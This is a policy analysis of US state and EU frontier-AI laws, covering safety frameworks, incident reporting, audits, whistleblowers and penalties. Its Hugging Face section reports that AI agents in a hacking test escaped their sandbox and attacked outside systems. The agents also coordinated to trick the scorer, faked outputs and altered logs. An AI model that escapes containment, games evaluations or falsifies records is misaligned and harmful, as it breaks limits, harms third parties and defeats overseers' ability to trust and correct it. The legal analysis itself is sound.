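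New York's office may pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Starting in 2028, it must also publish an annual report, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's list of documents that officials may forward includes incident reports and reports from employees, but not the internal-use summaries. The state's annual public report covers only incidents, so Californians may never learn, even in general terms, what the summaries contain.

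Keeping the summaries secret has a reasonable purpose. A detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help a thief or a rival, and a company that expected publication might write less. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from noticing when an assessment leaves out an obvious danger, so the value of the summaries depends on whether state officials have the expertise to read them critically.

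### What companies have published under SB 53

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. OpenAI may have had a framework in place before then, since a company can use an existing policy and its Preparedness Framework was already public.

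Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the document they wrote for the law separate from an older voluntary policy. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that differs from what the law requires. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond its legal duties. A company can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and only what the law requires in the legal one. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it wrote under the Act, so a promise made elsewhere may not be enforceable in the same way. However, OpenAI's legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases, so a state lawyer could argue that the appendix is part of the legal framework.

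The current version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, after SB 53 was in force, and weakened the company's earlier commitment to pause development. Because Anthropic treats this policy as separate from its legal framework, SB 53's duty to justify material changes arguably did not apply, though Anthropic did publish the new version with a list of revisions. In its announcement about SB 53, the company had praised the law for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments, but that protection is weaker for commitments outside the legal framework.

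The frameworks differ in the risks they cover. SB 53 requires developers to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes carried out by models without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. Anthropic lists cyber offence, the same four kinds of weapon, and sabotage and loss of control by AI. OpenAI covers cyber offence, those weapons and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. The Code also lists manipulation as a risk, but SB 53 does not. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and sets no capability tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

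OpenAI's coverage is narrower than the law's in two places. First, its definition of systemic risk mentions more than 50 deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. However, OpenAI presents the figure as an example and says elsewhere that it means the risks defined in the law. Second, OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. SB 53's tenth subject covers all catastrophic risk from internal use, including risk from a model evading oversight. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would create a different kind of risk, even if the model did exactly what the employee asked.

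#### Thresholds for cyberattacks

Thresholds for cyber offence allow a closer comparison of how precise frameworks are. OpenAI's framework has three tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks that keep them from attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI bases its decision partly on test scores it set in advance, but the framework does not include them, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

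METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers may copy, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. In its August 2025 version, a model reaches an example cyber tier if it can succeed half the time at attack exercises that would take a median human expert eight hours. Someone with suitable exercises and access to the model could check this, whereas checking whether help for small organisations was "substantial" would require knowing what OpenAI means by the word.

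METR's threshold also has weaknesses, since the result depends on the choice of exercises and a model could help criminals a great deal with shorter tasks without reaching the tier. METR does not present its template as a recommendation. A sensible framework could combine a broad description of the danger with a published test score that triggers safeguards, so that readers could see when the company departed from its own test.

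OpenAI's second biological tier has a more exact baseline. It is based on how much the model helps people with basic technical training compared with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were today's internet, it would rise each time a company released another helpful AI model, and each new model might then appear to add little. But OpenAI does not define how much help is "meaningful", so a reader could not tell whether the 13-point gain in the biology trial would reach the tier.

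### Independent assessments of the frameworks

The most detailed scoring comes from Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Their study came out in December 2025, so it mostly measures what companies had promised voluntarily before SB 53 applied.

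The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion. The result was 51%, nearly three times the median. They repeated this for each of the four parts of risk management:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
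| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, for example by appointing an executive responsible for risk. Copying would help much less with analysis, because no company did it well by this standard. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. In its later framework, OpenAI similarly wrote that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts.

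Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present in the document, not how well it would work or whether the company kept it. A company with careful habits and a short policy would therefore score badly. They acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement and that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their evidence is strongest on what an outsider can hold a company to, and this matters most for a law that enforces the company's own text.

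The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on public evidence and survey answers collected up to 3 June 2026, six days after OpenAI published its new framework and several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

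These five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but the institute concluded that the documents "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without top executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. Both problems concern subjects on SB 53's list, so a company can mention a subject and still leave out the part that would affect its decisions.

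The index and the SaferAI study use the same four headings, but the index gave Anthropic a B− and SaferAI gave it 34%, which look very different. The two assessments have different dates and use different standards. SaferAI measured companies against mature industries, while the institute's reviewers applied their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot reconstruct an average. The ranking is more informative than the letter grades, and both assessments put Anthropic first.

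Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated SB 53 itself against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment, because the law provides "disclosure of intent" where the principles call for verified compliance. SB 53's drafters chose disclosure over verification, so the low rating mostly reflects that choice. The scores for the frameworks are better evidence of the choice's drawbacks, because they show how little some disclosures commit a company to.

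The institute gave Mistral an F for its framework and urged it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral has signed the EU's code, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish only a summary, where necessary. The poor grade could therefore mean that Mistral has done little work, or that its work is in documents that only the regulator can read.

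## Which incidents must be reported

All four measures require developers to report incidents. They differ most in whether harm must occur before a report is due. SB 1047 would have required a report when an incident raised the risk of a disaster, while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly require one only after somebody has been hurt.

| Measure | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
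|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Incidents that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Attorney General |
| SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Amended RAISE | The same four kinds | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
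| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

Both states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### Raised risk or actual harm

Under the State of California's vetoed bill, an incident counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm in one of these ways:

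- the model acted on its own, other than at a user's request;
- somebody stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights escaped or came out by accident;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- somebody used the model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

SB 53's list, in the text archived by AGORA, is narrower:

1. a death or physical injury that follows from somebody accessing, altering or taking a frontier model's weights without authorisation;
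2. harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materialises;
3. a death or physical injury that happens because a frontier model is out of control;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Legislature copied this list almost word for word. Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm.

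If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the incident to California or New York. SB 1047 would have required the developer to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The 24-hour rule would not require a report either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer that learned that terrorists had its weights would not have to warn anyone under SB 53 until an attack had hurt somebody.

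The catastrophic-risk category depends on what counts as such a risk having "materialised". If a model gives expert help with a chemical attack that kills 12 people, the developer could argue that the risk never materialised, because the law defines it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The state could reply that the attack is the kind of event the definition describes, and that the category sets no minimum for the resulting harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) takes the developer's narrower reading, and objects that a law limited to mass harm tells the government little it would not already know.

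### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no equivalent of the American threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, so a single death is enough. The developer still has to judge whether lesser harm is "serious" and whether its model led to the harm.

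Article 55 requires a report without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives signatories specific deadlines for the first report, counted from when they become aware of their model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- ten days for a death;
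- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The deadline for reporting a death is twice as long as the one for a cybersecurity breach. This makes some sense if the deadlines are meant to contain damage that could still spread, and it may also take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. After the first report, the signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

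The Act's definition does not include a cybersecurity breach by itself. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach leads to one of the harms the Act lists.

### When the deadline starts

SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term the law does not define. New York's rule is closer to SB 1047's, because its 72 hours can start before the developer has reached a conclusion. If an engineer finds signs on 1 March that a model has tampered with its logs, and a company committee decides on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident, the company could argue in California that its report is due on 4 April. In New York, the report would be due on 4 March if the engineer's evidence was enough for a reasonable belief.

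Under New York's wording, a company gains less by investigating slowly. The company still makes the first judgement about when the evidence was sufficient, but the state can check that judgement against dated messages and logs.

The first report can be short in both states. The reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can choose to add to the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the victim of an AI attack could tell the state even if the developer did not. Officials do not have to review reports from the public.

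The Code calls for much more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the cause. A regulator that received only the American form would usually have to ask more questions to tell whether the danger had passed.

### Using a federal report instead

Both states let a developer follow a federal reporting scheme instead of the state's own, once the state office has designated that scheme by regulation. A federal law, regulation or guidance document qualifies if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The developer then declares that it will use the federal scheme, and the state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standards.

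The state decides whether the federal scheme is good enough, which it would not do under pre-emption, and must withdraw the designation if the scheme no longer qualifies. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rules also breaks state law, so federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could become binding on that developer.

A federal rule with a ten-day deadline could easily qualify in California, but New York might not accept it as equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline. New York also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California does not, so its emergency office might not learn of incidents involving companies that switch to federal reporting.

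SB 1047 had no such option. It simply would not have applied where federal law pre-empted it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best available case for testing these definitions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. The agents reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories.

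Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and announced this the next day.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days of work at OpenAI. Two of the three worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

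The agents also tried to hide their cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though all the fakes the investigators saw were trial attempts that were easy to notice. Some agents altered action logs, but the investigators did not see them change the original records. The agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

### Whether the break-in was reportable

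No court has applied any of the four definitions to these events, so the answers are open to legal argument. They also depend on the assumption that the models were above the compute thresholds. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the internal model that drove the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

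Three of SB 53's categories fit this incident poorly. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the categories for loss of control and model weights both require a death or injury, and nobody has reported one. The category for catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the known damage is far below the $1 billion threshold.

The remaining category is deception. When Arnold and Llerena analysed the incident in July, they found each part of it uncertain, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August evidence strengthens the case for deception. The category does not require a human victim, and the scorer and logs belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that tricking a scorer is cheating on a test, not subverting the company's "controls or monitoring", but the attempts to alter logs are harder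 to explain that way.

The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking within a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply. A test of whether a model would falsify its logs would be a clearer example of what the legislature meant to exclude. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* disagrees, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

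The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries does so. OpenAI could also argue that the models lacked the protections on its public products. In later tests, it found that its production setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

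However, OpenAI's own report calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". The legal definition of catastrophic risk also covers risk from developing and using a model internally, so safeguards on public products do not by themselves rule out an increase in that risk. But SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase. A company could therefore argue that an incident added little to the known risk if it had already rated its model as extremely dangerous, but would have a weaker excuse for not reporting the same incident if it had underestimated the model.

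The evidence supports a reasonable argument for reporting under SB 53, but not a clear duty to report. RAISE uses the same definition, so the answer would be the same under that act, which was not yet in force in July.

The incident would have qualified for reporting more easily under SB 1047. The agents acted in ways nobody had requested, and the controls meant to isolate them failed. Either fact would have made the incident reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed that condition, but the state would not have had to prove deception or overcome an exclusion for evaluations. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

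In the EU, the incident resembles a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code gives signatories five days to report. OpenAI has signed the Code, so counting from 20 July, its first report would have been due by 25 July. It could have argued that the internal model was never on the EU market. This argument would not work for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale there, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to an estimate in Greenblatt's summary. OpenAI might also have argued that the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's own definition.

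### When OpenAI discovered the problem

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that well before the attack, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments and failed to act on them. The table applies the states' time limits to what OpenAI knew on four dates, assuming each event was reportable.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
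|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were probing the internal network | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | An internal service had been compromised at administrator level | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

Under SB 1047, California could have argued that the compromise discovered on 5 July was a critical failure of technical controls, which would have made a report due three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had already taken the service offline and made repairs before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July. But it would have given the Attorney General a reason to ask whether the repairs were good enough. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen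 a week after the attack ended.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. An internal team noticed the unauthorised internet access in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications in early July. American courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so OpenAI could not safely rely on its leaders' ignorance. The independent investigators did not examine how well OpenAI handled the warnings, so the public record on this point comes mainly from the company.

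### What officials and OpenAI have said

California's emergency office holds that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow made his statement 16 days before OpenAI and the independent investigators published their reports, so he could not consider their published evidence about faked outputs and altered logs. The statement doesn't bind a court, but a developer facing a similar incident could cite it as a sign of how the office interprets the law.

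KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED does not identify a filing under SB 53. OpenAI's technical report, in its account of the initial response, describes contact with Hugging Face, other affected companies and outside experts but mentions no regulator.

The European Commission has been no clearer in public. In Soares's article of 30 July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response "silence". Reports under the Code go to the authorities, not the public, so the silence does not show whether OpenAI filed one.

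### Proposals to widen the duty

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the 5 July compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which could have served as a warning.

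Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues that extra monitoring and staff could burden newer companies more than OpenAI and protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepts that the safeguards may also be necessary (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection is stronger against continuous monitoring than against a short report about an incident the developer has already found.

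Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that reveal something important about risk, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. They would let a developer send a brief notice while containing the problem and give the details later. A broader definition would bring more false alarms, and state offices would need staff who could tell which reports mattered. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a form with four questions, especially when the alternative is to wait until somebody is injured.

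## Who checks the developer's claims and what a breach costs

California's emergency office took its position on the Hugging Face break-in before any independent account was public. SB 53 would not have given the office one, because the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check what a developer publishes or files. The other measures add outside auditors, independent testers or officials with stronger powers, but none uses all three.

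### Outside auditors

Starting in 2026, California's SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill's safety duties. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, and would have had to report any breach it identified and assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full one.

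A state agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, a year after the audit duty would have begun. The first auditors might therefore have had only "best practices" to follow, and few existed in the field.

California legislators removed SB 53's audit clause before passing the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the clause had matched the emphasis the governor's experts placed on independent evaluation in their report. New York's amended act has no audit requirement either.

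Illinois has since revived the idea of independent audits. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the state became the first to require them of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to outside verification.

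The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

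The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The report must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The act does not ask the auditor to test the model or decide whether its risks are acceptable. Suppose a framework promises ten working days of biological testing before each release, but access records show that the testers had six. The auditor should report the missing days if it considers them material. If the framework had promised six days, the auditor would have nothing to report, even if most biologists thought six too few.

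The company must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on company premises. Those limits could make it hard for the auditor to defend a finding that the company disputes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois officials may ask for the report, but they will receive it with the redactions the act allows, so their access will be weaker than what SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General. The act's audit rules set no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028. DLA Piper (2026) says the impact of the audits remains to be seen.

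The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, who will usually want to be rehired the next year. Financial auditing has the same weakness, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and required those auditors to rotate their lead partners. The Illinois audit rules include neither an inspection board nor a rotation requirement.

Two California bills before the legislature in 2026 addressed who checks developers' claims. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and meet standards of conduct and independence. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves against some injury claims, giving them a reason to seek checks voluntarily. Certifiers could also have competed for clients by being lenient, so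 the value of certification would have depended heavily on how readily the state withdrew its approval.

### Independent testers under the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice relies on outside evaluators, who test the model itself. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model's systemic risks in addition to its own staff's tests. It may go without them in two situations:

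- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that has already gone through the required assessment;
- the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days.

The exception for similar models avoids repeating expensive tests after a minor update. It is riskier for a new model, because the company has to judge the similarity before any outsider has tested the model. Another exception covers a company that can't find evaluators, but the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply often, because there are few qualified evaluators for some dangers, such as biological weapons. A company might also fail to attract evaluators because it offered too little time or access.

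In either case the company has to explain itself to the AI Office in its model report, so an official can challenge a weak excuse, though the public may never see the explanation.

The code also requires checks inside the company. Under Commitment 8, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risk, and give those responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these rules with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for companies. Assurance staff can see more than a visiting evaluator can, but they are employed by the company whose decisions they question.

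### What officials can demand

The EU's AI Office would normally start an investigation by requesting information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must state its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). A company can be fined for refusing a request even if it has broken no other rule (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

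In the earlier example of a biology trial with 60 participants, the office could ask for the participants' plans and the experts' grades. If those left the result in doubt, the office could run its own tests on the model. No American state has an express power like this under its frontier law.

The office will need enough people to use its powers. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the EU added 38 staff to supervise companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek, and that investigators may interview employees.

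New York is setting up a smaller regulator, an office within its Department of Financial Services. A large developer must renew its registration every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model or other registered information changes. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. The office will publish a list of registered developers, so the public can see which companies accept that they are covered.

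Large developers pay the office's costs in "pro rata shares", though the text from the New York State Legislature doesn't define what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. With these fees, the office won't depend entirely on the state's general budget to pay its expert staff.

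The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information, after giving it notice and a hearing. Only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the larger penalties also apply to a missing disclosure statement.

The office's power to make rules may matter more than its fines. It can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as information after an incident or copies of their safety frameworks. It could use this power to ask for test details left out of public summaries, although a developer might challenge a rule that went beyond transparency.

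California has no comparable office. SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to examine a model or demand test records. The Attorney General can use general investigative powers, including subpoenas, once there are signs of a violation. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's audit rules and safety guidance, but the Attorney General would still have enforced the law.

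### Employees who report problems

Officials who cannot inspect a company depend heavily on its staff. *California SB 53* (2025) bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, which can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

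The protection against retaliation is strong. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after she reports that it skipped a promised test. She must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can block the dismissal while the case continues and order the company to pay her legal fees if she wins.

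Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses.

Covered employees include only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who writes training code might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but may not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

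Late amendments also removed contractors from SB 53's protection, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this left outside testers and auditors unprotected. They are the people most likely to know whether a company has described its tests accurately. SB 1047 would have covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It would also have protected reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company had complied with every law.

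Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed special rules for one industry. They argued that existing law already protected AI workers and that people could reasonably disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger". The governor's experts countered the first argument well by pointing out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal. A law that protects only reports of illegality would not protect an employee who reported a dangerous but legal release.

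New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, but a general state law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022 it has also covered many independent contractors, so New York may protect an outside tester better than California does. The European Commission has opened a tool through which staff can report suspected violations confidentially.

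### When a broken promise becomes a violation

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a large developer to "comply with" its own safety framework, and failing to do so is a violation even if nobody is harmed.

The company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

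This defence covers statements, but not failures to follow the framework. Suppose a company promises ten days of testing in its framework. An outside laboratory tells the company that it completed all ten, and the company repeats this in its model report, but the laboratory actually stopped after six. The company has a good defence for the false statement, because it had reason to trust the laboratory. It has no such defence for failing to run the promised tests, though a court could lower the penalty because the company was honest.

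A company has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, so it could decide on Monday to shorten its tests, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. The state could argue that the old framework remained binding until the company published the change. That is the better reading of a law that relies on publication, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

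### Whether the law rewards vague promises

When developers are liable for breaking their promises, a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to write "appropriate testing" instead of "ten working days".

Defenders of the law reply that having to publish a framework discourages companies from writing an empty one, because they may lose business or staff to a company with a better one. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a common legal duty, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that such a duty would let them compete while staying open about dangerous capabilities.

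The duty to justify changes helps only if a company has already made a precise promise. Replacing "ten working days" with "appropriate testing" would be embarrassing to justify, but the duty does nothing if the company wrote "appropriate testing" from the start. It therefore gives companies no reason to make precise promises, and may discourage such promises, since a company that expects its methods to change will not want to explain each revision in public.

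Failing to publish a "compliant document" is a violation in itself, so the state could sue over a framework that does not really describe the company's approach to one of the required subjects. Such a case is easier to bring in New York because its law requires detail.

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 depended on an unclear promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as having "High" cyber capability. The group said this rating required OpenAI to have protections against the model itself acting deceptively or evading control.

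OpenAI denied any violation, Fortune reported that month. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models with both high cyber capability and the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that degree of autonomy, although it based this partly on indirect tests.

The dispute supports both sides of the argument. Outsiders spotted a possible breach within days, which they could not have done if the framework had been private. But the company could defend itself by pointing to ambiguity in its own text. A court might interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but nothing in SB 53 requires it to.

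### What a breach would cost

The table shows the maximum penalty under each law for a hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train. It also shows how long the company would take to earn the amount of each penalty. For this comparison, the model counts as just above SB 1047's cost threshold.

| Law | First violation | Later violation | Time to earn the maximum |
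|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| Amended RAISE | $1 million | $3 million | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| RAISE as first passed | $10 million | $30 million | 4.4 hours, then 13 hours |
| SB 1047, for certain harmful violations | $10 million | $30 million | 4.4 hours, then 13 hours |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million | 11 days |

Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments, gives the same maximum penalties for Illinois as for the amended RAISE Act.

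SB 1047 would have set penalties at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. They would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage, or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, the developer would have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. If computing became cheaper, the penalty for an equally dangerous model would have fallen.

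Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and an injunction (a court order to stop). The bill would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to avoid paying. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, although the state can seek other remedies under general law.

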